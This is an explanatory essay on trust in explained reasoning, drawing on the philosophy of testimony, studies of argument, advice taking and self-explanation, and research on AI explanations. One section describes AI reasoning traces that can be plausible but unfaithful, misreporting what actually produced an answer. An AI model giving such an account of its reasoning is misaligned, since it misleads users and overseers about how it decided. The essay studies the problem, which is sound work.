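# Why people trust explained reasoning, and what happens when the reasoning comes from an AI system

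## What does it mean to trust an answer because of its explanation?

People learn much of what they know from others, who often give reasons for what they say. An explanation of reasoning is one party's account to another of the considerations that support a claim or led to a decision. Philosophers have long asked when such an account entitles a hearer to believe the claim, and psychologists have measured how it affects agreement and learning. Computer scientists now study explanations too, because AI systems show text about their thinking beside their answers. Researchers in all three fields ask how much an explanation raises people's trust in an answer, and whether that trust goes to correct answers.

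Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure sprains her ankle and asks her doctor which painkiller to buy. He recommends paracetamol rather than ibuprofen. He might stop there, or he might add that ibuprofen makes the kidneys hold on to salt and water, which raises blood pressure and works against her tablets. That evening she asks a chatbot the same question. It gives the same advice and, when she asks why, the same explanation about the kidneys. The advice is sound in each case, but her grounds for accepting it differ.

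### Taking someone's word and following an argument

When the doctor gives advice without an explanation, the patient has only the doctor's word to rely on. Philosophers call this testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the term for every case in which one person tells another something and the other accepts it, not just for statements in court. David Hume held that we are justified in believing witnesses only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that children believe what they hear long before they could have gathered that evidence, so the disposition to believe must be natural, and experience later restrains it.

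Philosophers still disagree about when a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Hume's followers require her to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, while Reid's followers hold that she may believe the speaker unless something counts against the speaker or the claim. Reid's view apparently allows a reader to believe a random blogger, and Hume's seems to deny a traveller the right to believe a stranger's directions to her hotel. The patient may believe her doctor on either view, since she knows his qualifications and his record with her. A first-time chatbot user may have no positive reasons to trust its answer and no particular grounds for suspicion, in which case Reid's view would allow her to believe it and Hume's would not.

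On a third account, the reason to trust comes from the act of telling. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker who tells someone something takes open responsibility for its truth, and Moran argues that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper, whom the speaker has not assured of anything, seems to have just as good a reason to believe what she overhears.

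Once the doctor adds the sentence about kidneys, the patient has more to go on than the doctor's word. *Role of Trust in Argumentation* (Dutilh Novaes, 2020) describes how a hearer can learn something new from an argument by believing its premises and grasping how they bear on the conclusion. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. The friend can take her word for it, but if he works through the proof himself, he no longer needs to rely on her. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) says that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust".

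Explained medical advice seldom lets a patient judge the advice entirely for herself. She can check that the doctor's reasoning is consistent, and she can catch a false premise. If his reason depends on tablets she stopped taking last month, she can tell that he is working from an old record, which she could not have learned from the advice alone. But she still relies on his word that ibuprofen affects the kidneys. O'Neill likewise argues that a patient who cannot judge the information about an operation for herself may rely on the surgeon who explains it, and that she is then already trusting an adviser. Most explained answers combine argument, which the hearer can check, with testimony, which she has to trust, and how much there is of each depends on what she already knows.

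A listener who cannot check the premises of an explanation may still learn something from them. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in a different debate, two detectives each report that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. A listener who hears only the conclusion will think the detectives agree. If she asks for their reasons, she will find that they agree on the number of thieves but disagree about who the thief was.

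It is less clear how far a lay person should weigh an expert's reasons for herself. The same entry describes Linda Zagzebski's view that an authority's testimony replaces the hearer's other reasons rather than adding to them. If so, the patient's sense that the kidney story is convincing adds nothing once the doctor has spoken. Lackey objects that this rule could justify a congregant in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says women are inferior to men. Lackey thinks the hearer should instead treat the expert's word as a very strong reason and weigh it with the others.

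### Why it is true, and how the speaker came to believe it

Now suppose the doctor never thought about kidneys. His prescribing software flashed a warning when he typed "ibuprofen", so he switched to paracetamol, and he supplied the physiology when the patient asked. The physiology explains why the advice is right, but not how he reached it. "The computer warned me" would explain how he reached it, though it would be a poorer argument for the advice. The patient needs the physiology to check the advice, but knowing how he reached it is more useful to her for judging how far to rely on him when the software is down.

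In research on AI explanations, faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, which includes the warning that an explanation can argue correctly for the solution to a task and still misdescribe how the model decided. Plausibility is how convincing the stated reasoning is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

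*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can add a component to a model and train it on examples of written explanations to put the model's decisions into words. The component learns what explanations look like, but nothing in that training guarantees that its text matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and think that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

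*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that plausibility is also independent of whether the answer is right. The doctor gave the right answer with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. A chatbot could recommend ibuprofen because it reduces swelling, and report that reason faithfully and convincingly, even though the advice is wrong for this patient. The weakest kind of explanation is the placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as "take paracetamol, because that is the one you should take".

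Displayed reasoning is any text that an AI system shows as its thinking or its reasons. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its final answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened and rewritten version of the trace that users see instead. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model or a person produces after reaching the answer. Even a trace that comes before the answer may be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what led to the answer.

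### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a source, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the source's advice, and researchers usually measure it by how often they adopt it. The two can differ widely. O'Neill observes that people tell pollsters they do not trust hospital consultants and are then cross when their operations are delayed. She gives more weight to conduct than to polls, provided people have an alternative. Somebody who mistrusts the water company can buy bottled water, so drinking from the tap is some evidence of trust. Where people have no alternative, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. The same applies to a user who adopts a chatbot's answer because she has nobody else to ask.

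Another weakness of questionnaires is that they can measure trust without specifying what someone is trusted to do. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that most people, if asked whether they trust fishmongers, would sensibly reply "To do what?" She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a reception class to read, but never to drive the school minibus. A single score for trust in "AI" or "the assistant" averages over such distinctions.

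Trustworthiness belongs to the source. In the same talk, O'Neill breaks it down into competence, honesty and reliability, which a person has to judge for the particular matter. Trust is the response to that judgement. She therefore rejects the common call for more trust as "a stupid aim", giving the example of investors who trusted Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", she says, "is the proper aim." In her Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can greatly benefit people in the business of duping others.

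Placing trust well depends partly on luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but it can be justified even if they are not. For example, a patient who checks a surgeon's credentials can be justified in trusting him even if he is a fraud whose credentials were skillfully forged.

Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply much of this to machines. For them, trust requires that the user has something to lose and can anticipate the impact of the model's decisions. They distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, and say that warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. The patient who reads the chatbot's sentence about kidneys is relying on its reasoning, while one who knows how often the chatbot has been right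 about drug interactions is relying on its observed behaviour. Researchers call trust calibrated when it is high where a source is right and low where it is wrong.

### What a rise in trust leaves open

A hypothetical example shows the difference between more trust and better-placed trust. A reader sees 200 answers from a chatbot, 100 right and 100 wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. Without explanations, she accepts 60 right answers and 50 wrong ones. With merely persuasive explanations, which are equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, she accepts 75 right answers and 65 wrong ones. With informative explanations, which let her spot errors, she accepts 75 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

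Discrimination is the share of right answers she accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts. Accuracy is the share of all her verdicts that are correct. Without explanations, she accepts 60 right answers and rejects 50 wrong ones, so 110 of her 200 verdicts are correct, or 55%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
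| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points | 55% |
| Persuasive explanation | 75% | 65% | 70% | 10 points | 55% |
| Informative explanation | 75% | 35% | 55% | 40 points | 70% |

The persuasive explanations raise her overall acceptance by 15 points but don't improve her accuracy, because the 15 right answers she gains are offset by 15 more wrong ones. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and if a wrong painkiller does more harm than a needless refusal, she is worse off than before.

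If she accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, and there are equal numbers of each, her overall acceptance is (*a* + *b*)/2. Her accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, which equals one half plus half the discrimination, *a* − *b*. Acceptance depends on the sum of the two shares and accuracy on their difference, so either can change while the other stays the same.

This result depends on the chatbot giving equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 80% of its answers were right, the same acceptance rates would give accuracies of 58% without explanations, 67% with persuasive ones and 73% with informative ones. Persuasive explanations now appear to help, but only because they lead the reader to accept more answers when most answers are right. She would score 80% by accepting every answer unread. If only 20% were right, persuasive explanations would lower her accuracy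 from 52% to 43%, while informative ones would raise it to 67%. Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, stays at 10, 10 and 40 points throughout, so it is the better measure of how an explanation affects the reader's judgement.

An experimenter who recorded only how often readers accepted the answers would rank the explanations backwards. The persuasive explanations would seem successful, with an acceptance rate of 70% against 55%, and the informative ones would seem to have had no effect.

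## Why do people want reasons before they accept a claim or a decision?

People may ask for reasons to check a claim from someone they have no grounds to trust. They may also have an opinion already and want to know whether the other person's is better founded. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether the bank treated her fairly. Psychologists have mostly studied these motives separately, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

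### Checking a claim without trusting the speaker

People depend heavily on what others tell them, but a speaker's interests seldom match a listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes gain by misleading. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that communication would stop being worthwhile if listeners had no way of filtering what they hear. They call the mental mechanisms for this epistemic vigilance. They distinguish it from distrust by comparing it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still give some attention to where everyone is going.

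A vigilant listener can check the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or the content, by asking whether the claim fits what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues think checking content takes very little effort, even though nobody can compare a new claim with everything she knows. To understand a remark, a listener has to bring to mind some beliefs that bear on it, and she notices any clash with those beliefs while working out what the speaker means.

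When a listener hears a claim that conflicts with what she believes, her response depends on how sure she is of her belief and how much she trusts the speaker. If a drunk in the street tells her there is a white elephant round the corner, she dismisses it. If a man she took to be in his early twenties says he is 29, she corrects her guess. If a reliable friend contradicts something she feels sure of, she has to either trust the friend less or give up the belief, and she may need to think about which.

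A speaker who expects this kind of resistance can get around it by arguing. In one of their examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does have one, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so outright, so she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy will probably accept this premise, either because he has noticed the visits himself or because he takes her word for them. He may have to trust Barbara about Steve's travels, but he can see for himself that a girlfriend in New York would explain them, and that this conflicts with his doubts.

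If this is right, an argument should be equally convincing whoever gives it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort people put into following the reasons, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. In a test of this idea, people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. Failing to find a difference is fairly weak evidence, though. Outside the laboratory, how much effort people put into following an argument may also matter more than how they evaluate it. According to *Trust is a two way street* (2025), people who trust their advisers are more likely to follow advice without examining it carefully. For example, a patient who trusts her doctor completely may hardly listen to his explanation about kidneys.

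The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues hold that people first believe what they hear and check it afterwards, if at all. They asked participants to learn some words of Hopi from statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a monishna was. They cite similar experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which automatic acceptance disappeared with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". This answers Gilbert, but it also suggests that people check little when a claim makes no difference to them.

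The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned the theory's basic claims. If most speakers were honest for reasons of their own, listeners would seldom need to be vigilant. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues instead that speakers are honest largely because listeners might catch them being dishonest. The two views are hard to tell apart by observation, because most everyday speech would be honest under either.

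Sperber and colleagues themselves think that vigilance works poorly outside face-to-face conversation. A reputation can spread among people who can't check it, and someone who hears the same opinion from ten acquaintances may not notice that all ten got it from the same source.

### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose an argumentative theory of reasoning, in which the main function of reasoning is to convince other people and to evaluate their arguments. Philosophers since antiquity have mostly seen reasoning as a way for a person to improve on her own intuitions. If the argumentative theory is correct, people would judge arguments well when the outcome matters to them, look mainly for arguments that support their own side, and reason best in discussion with people who disagree.

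There is evidence for each prediction. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final exam. Strong arguments had much more influence than weak ones on the students who would have to sit it. Even very young children find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. The best-known results on discussion come from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which ones they would turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people forget to check the odd number. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people solve the task alone, whereas groups have reached 80%. Few people expect so large a difference,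 and Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that even specialists underestimate the benefit of discussion.

Mike Oaksford and his colleagues suggested that group members might defer to whoever seems cleverest, or might try harder when others are present. Mercier and Sperber reply that, in the transcripts, most people change their minds only after someone convinces them that their first answer was wrong. Cleverness would also be a poor guide, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the card task. Paying people should make them try harder, but it generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

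It is harder to show that reasoning evolved for argument. Mercier and Sperber concede that skill in arguing is compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is for, and that there is hardly any archaeological evidence about how early humans argued. They rely more on the confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek support for what they already think. An advocate needs this bias, but a solitary thinker would do better without it. This suggests that reasoning evolved for argument, but a trait can suit a purpose without having evolved for it. Explaining why people want reasons today doesn't require the evolutionary claim. It depends more on whether good arguments persuade people better than bad ones, which is easier to test.

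### Good arguments and confident people

A rival explanation is that groups follow their most confident member. Zarnoth and Sniezek found some support for this in 1997, when they gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. Pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where that member was right and in 7 of the 12 where that member was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence. They first gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read a printed argument by an earlier participant that gave no sign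 of how confident its writer had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35.

The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is married and is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they cannot tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of the 166 online participants who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed to the right one after reading a single argument, and 62 of those could justify it. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle changed their minds.

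Among people who got the answer wrong, the more confident half changed their minds at least as often as the less confident half (42% against 36%, a difference that could be due to chance). To check that people were following the logic and not just the wording, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The answer now depended on whether Linda was married, so the old argument no longer worked, and only one of 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it.

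The researchers then had students at Neuchâtel solve the Linda puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% after discussion. All 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them somebody else was the most confident member. The analysis left out another group, which understood the logic but objected that widowers might count as neither married nor unmarried. Of the 55 students who reached the right answer in their groups, 31 then solved two new versions alone. One version had a different answer, so these students must have learned more than to repeat the earlier one.

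The last experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds, had more mixed results. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and the children's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as their correctness. Pairs of adults had shown the same pattern on a similar problem in 1967. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child who had worked out the answer may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose wrong answer seemed obvious.

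In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

These problems all have an answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Discussion is less reliable when nobody has the concepts needed to see the answer. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study in which 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. The wrong answer may have had more sensible arguments behind it. The patient with the sprained ankle is in much the same position as the children because he or she cannot check the claim about kidneys.

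### Judging one's own arguments as someone else's

In another experiment, reported in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), people evaluated their own arguments without knowing it. The researchers gave 237 people in the United States five logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. Then they showed the problems again, each with an answer and explanation from another participant, and let people change their minds. But on one problem, they presented each participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

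Among the participants who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They were also fairly good at choosing which to reject, rejecting 66% of their arguments for invalid answers but only 41% of those for valid ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer as they wrote. We can therefore compare how the same people treated an argument while writing it and when they later took it for someone else's. The table gives the results for those who did not notice the switch.

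| | Valid answers kept or accepted | Invalid answers kept or accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, while writing the argument | 76% | 80% | −4 points |
| Experiment 2, taking it for someone else's | 57% | 31% | 26 points |
| Experiment 1, taking it for someone else's | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

Writing an argument did not help people tell their good answers from their bad ones. They mostly justified what they already thought. They were more discerning when the argument seemed to come from someone who disagreed with them.

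Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out a weakness in the analysis, which left out the roughly half of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. They had tended to do better on the problems, so perhaps the others weren't paying much attention. Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own words, but it doesn't explain why they rejected more invalid arguments than valid ones. Those who noticed the switch also tended to reject the invalid arguments on the unaltered problems. The objection applies better to the headline figures of 56% and 58% (the rejection rate in the second experiment), which describe the less observant half of the sample and may not hold for everyone else.

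Trouche and colleagues connect their result with older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. So readers are likely to examine an explanation much more closely when they dislike the answer. Likewise, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion helps most when people want the same outcome but disagree about something.

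### Seeing one's own reasons and not the adviser's

People often have to weigh an opinion that comes without any argument. Psychologists study this by asking someone for an estimate, showing her an adviser's estimate and letting her revise her own. They then calculate the weight she gave the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a glass holds 200 coins, an adviser says 300, and she settles on 225. She moved 25 of the possible 100 coins toward the advice, so the weight she gave it, which measures reliance rather than trust, is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she adopted it.

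Most people give advice too little weight. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample other opinions, calls this the most consistent finding in the field. Averaging the estimates is usually the best strategy. If the glass holds 260 coins, the average of 200 and 300 is off by 10, whereas her revised guess is off by 35. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) add that people lose more accuracy as the number of advisers grows, because they give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight.

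Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for people's habit of giving their own estimate more weight than an adviser's. The usual explanation, which Yaniv developed, is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. If so, people would want the adviser's reasons so they could compare the two estimates fairly, and should give the advice more weight once they knew those reasons.

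Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, doubt that this fully explains why people discount advice. They note that in earlier experiments people discounted advice even about novel situations, where they had little more information than the adviser. They also reject the idea that people simply stick to their first estimate, since people still discount advice that arrives before they have seen the question. They argue that people discount advice because they have too much confidence in themselves and too little trust in the adviser.

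Studies in China tested this with photographs of coins in a glass. In the first study, 50 participants gave an anonymous adviser's advice an average weight of 0.24. On scales from 0 to 6, they rated their confidence in their own estimates at 3.43 and their trust in the advice at 2.22. Together, the two ratings accounted for about half of the variation in weight. In a second study, blurred photographs lowered confidence and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45. In a third, participants gave advice a weight of 0.51 when they thought the adviser was trained and 0.20 when they thought the adviser was untrained.

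The comparison between trained and untrained advisers is good evidence that an adviser's standing matters, although the trained adviser's estimates were also more accurate and closer to the participants' own. The trust ratings are weaker evidence. Most of the questions asked how accurate the advice was, and participants answered them after revising their estimates, so anyone who had moved towards the advice had a motive to rate it highly. These results also do not rule out Yaniv's explanation. People who can see only their own reasons may be overconfident for that reason, and may distrust an adviser because they do not know how he reached his estimate. A direct test would vary whether advisers give their reasons, but Wang and Du's advisers never gave any.

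Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks. According to a thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but they live in a world where people exploit the trusting. A commentator on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* links discounting to epistemic vigilance, saying that people favour their own beliefs because what others tell them may be misleading, and that argument lets them recover some of the good advice they would otherwise waste. Another chapter of the thesis, *Context of advice*, notes that the correct weight varies between experiments. Giving both opinions equal weight is right when both parties are equally accurate, but it gives an expert adviser too little. Even the weight of 0.51 for Wang and Du's trained adviser may have been too low.

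### Reasons for a refusal

Someone who is refused a bank loan may want to know why, even though the decision stands whether or not she agrees with it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk, who review the research on explanations in the workplace, trace the interest in such cases to the early 1980s, when justice researchers began asking how explanations affect people's sense of fair treatment.

*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), the main synthesis, is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 54 independent samples from earlier studies. It found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and whether they responded with cooperation, retaliation or withdrawal. Explanations helped most when the outcome was unfavourable, and people seldom ask for reasons when they get what they wanted.

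Shaw and colleagues drew their predictions from the fairness theory of Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano. According to this theory, a person who has lost out blames the decision-maker if she thinks he could have acted differently and should have. With an excuse, he claims that he could not have acted differently ("head office has frozen all lending"), and with a justification, he claims that he should not have ("a loan this size would have put your house at risk"). Without an explanation, she has to judge both points herself, and may well assume the worst.

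The quality of an explanation matters as well as its presence. In *Explanations: if, when, and how they aid service recovery*, a study of customers' reactions to service failures, apologies and excuses satisfied people better than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was a good one. Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions*, still considered it an open question how far findings about explanations applied to job applicants outside the laboratory.

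The best objection to using this research as a guide to trust is that it measures whether people feel fairly treated, not whether they are. A manager who rejects an applicant out of prejudice and gives her a polished excuse may leave her feeling better treated than an honest manager who gives no reason. The excuse then makes a bad decision easier to accept, much as the persuasive explanations in the earlier example led the reader to accept more wrong answers.

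### Answering for a reason

Reasons can also protect the person who receives them, because a speaker who gives a reason becomes answerable for it. On Moran's account of testimony, someone who tells another person something takes responsibility for its truth. Giving a reason adds to that responsibility. Suppose the bank's manager says he refused the loan because the applicant has been in her job for less than a year. This gives her something specific to dispute, which a refusal without a reason would not. She can show that he has the date wrong, argue that a year is irrelevant given her savings, or complain if he lends to a colleague of hers who started in the same month.

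People seem able to keep track of such commitments. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments by Lance Rips and colleagues in which participants could follow what each speaker in an argument had committed to and tell who had the burden of proof. The experiments don't show that people ask for reasons in order to use this skill. The protection also depends on whether someone can be held to the reason later, and it is far from obvious that anyone can be when the speaker is a chatbot.

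Having to answer for a decision can make it worse. Mercier and Sperber predict that people will lean towards choices they can easily justify, even when another choice would be better. The manager may turn down an unusual but sound applicant because a refusal under the one-year rule would be easier to defend than the loan. He may also have decided on instinct and found the rule afterwards, as most people did when they wrote arguments for their quick answers to the logic problems. The applicant would then be wrong about why he refused her, but she could still come back after a year and hold him to what he said.

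## How do explanations help people learn, and whom do learners believe?

Someone who accepts good advice without a reason learns one fact, but if she understands the reason, she may be able to apply it to cases her adviser never mentioned. For example, a patient who knows why ibuprofen is bad for her blood pressure might think to ask about naproxen, a closely related painkiller. Educational psychologists measure this kind of learning by setting new problems after a lesson. In their experiments, people have often learned more from explanations they worked out themselves than from those somebody else wrote.

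### Explaining to oneself

Physics textbooks print worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step, but they seldom give reasons for the steps. A solution may say "choosing the x- and y-axes as shown" and leave the student to work out why. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self explanations*, recorded what students said aloud while studying mechanics examples. There were eight students, according to a follow-up paper by Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. The four who did better on later problems averaged 82% correct and had offered 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had offered 2.8.

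These students chose how much to explain, so perhaps the more able ones explained more. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, point out that the good students also spent longer on the examples.

In the follow-up, researchers asked pupils to explain a text to test whether explaining itself helps. Fourteen pupils aged 13 and 14 read 101 sentences about blood circulation, each on its own sheet, and explained what each one meant. Ten others read the passage twice. The researchers counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. For example, one pupil read two sentences saying that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and that the two sides pump blood to different places. The pupil added that this was "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which neither sentence had mentioned.

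Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One harder question was how a snake bite on the ankle could kill someone quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. The passage didn't discuss snakes, but pupils could work out the answer from the fact that the same blood travels round the whole body.

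The explainers may have done better partly because they had more time. Explaining took the pupils 2 hours 5 minutes on average, and rereading took 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenters may also have helped the explainers by directing their attention. They interrupted them at 22 points to ask what a part of the system was for, and some of the hard questions depended on knowing what the parts were for.

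*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) gives a better estimate of the size of the effect by pooling 69 comparisons from later experiments, with 5,917 participants. Learners prompted to explain scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who were not (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner prompted to explain would score higher than about 71% of those who were not.

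| Comparisons included | Number | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 |
| Other group had no added explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| Other group read ready-made explanations | 6 | 0.35 |
| Other group used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| Self-explainers studied for longer | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups studied for equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

The extra time spent explaining probably accounts for some of the benefit, but 47 of the 69 comparisons lacked the figures needed to check. Bisra describes an experiment in which McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave a comparison group of schoolchildren extra mathematics problems to fill the time, and those children did about as well as the ones who explained. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests given straight afterwards, but much less evidence of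 gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay.

Self-explanation may work because it supplies facts the textbook left out, which Hausmann and VanLehn call the coverage hypothesis. The biology passage stated the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts it described, and Chi and colleagues thought that spelling out every connection would make textbooks ridiculously long. But if missing facts were the only reason, a ready-made explanation containing them should teach just as well. In Bisra's analysis, self-explainers still did better by 0.35, an estimate based on six studies. The other possibility is that learners gain from the work of explaining, because it makes them connect new information with what they know and notice what they don't understand.

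### Looking for patterns and missing exceptions

The psychologists Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo argue that to explain why something is so is to show that it follows from a general pattern. A person who tries to explain a set of cases will therefore look for a pattern that covers as many of them as possible.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested how explaining affects learning, using pictures of eight imaginary robots of two kinds. People could sort six of the robots correctly by body shape, which was easy to notice, and all eight by foot shape, which was harder to notice. People who explained why each robot belonged to its kind discovered the rule about feet more often than people who described the robots.

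Explaining can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. Somebody learning English who explains "walked" and "talked" by a rule about adding "-ed" may take longer to learn "went". *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments, one about vehicles and one about people, in which a broad pattern held for most cases but failed for others. Participants who had to explain the cases learned to classify them less well than participants who did not. Those who explained kept looking for a rule when they would have done better to memorise the individual cases.

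This result supports the theory better than another demonstration of improved learning would, because if explaining only made people pay more attention or try harder, it should have helped with the exceptions too. According to *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a growing number of studies have found that prompts to explain improve some aspects of learning and impair others. Learners can also explain things wrongly and then think they understand them.

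### Reading someone else's explanation

An explanation written by a teacher is more likely to be correct, and it can help a learner who is stuck. Yet Berthold and Renkl (2010), in *How to Foster Active Processing of Explanations in Instructional Communication*, say that such explanations very often do not help people learn. *Learning from Instructional Explanations* summarises a research review by Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl, which found that ready-made explanations often had minimal effects, partly because they were not tied to what learners were thinking about at the time.

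Berthold and Renkl suspect that people read explanations passively. A learner can follow and agree with each sentence without using what it says. A teacher writing for a whole class also can't know which step a particular pupil has missed, whereas a pupil explaining the material to herself can concentrate on the step that puzzles her.

Chi and colleagues cite Webb's review of 19 studies of pupils learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Pupils who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving explanations had few significant links with achievement. Pupils who already understood the material presumably did most of the explaining, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments.

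Ready-made explanations helped learners in some experiments. Lee and Anderson describe one by Lovett, in which students learned to calculate probabilities and then faced problems quite unlike those they had practised. Students who had studied worked examples did better if they read explanations than if they explained the examples themselves, but self-explainers did better among those who had solved the practice problems on their own. Renkl gave student teachers a button that displayed an explanation on demand. It helped them with unfamiliar problems, and those who knew least at the start used it most. Bisra discusses a study by Cho and Jonassen in which learners did best when they compared their own explanations with ready-made ones.

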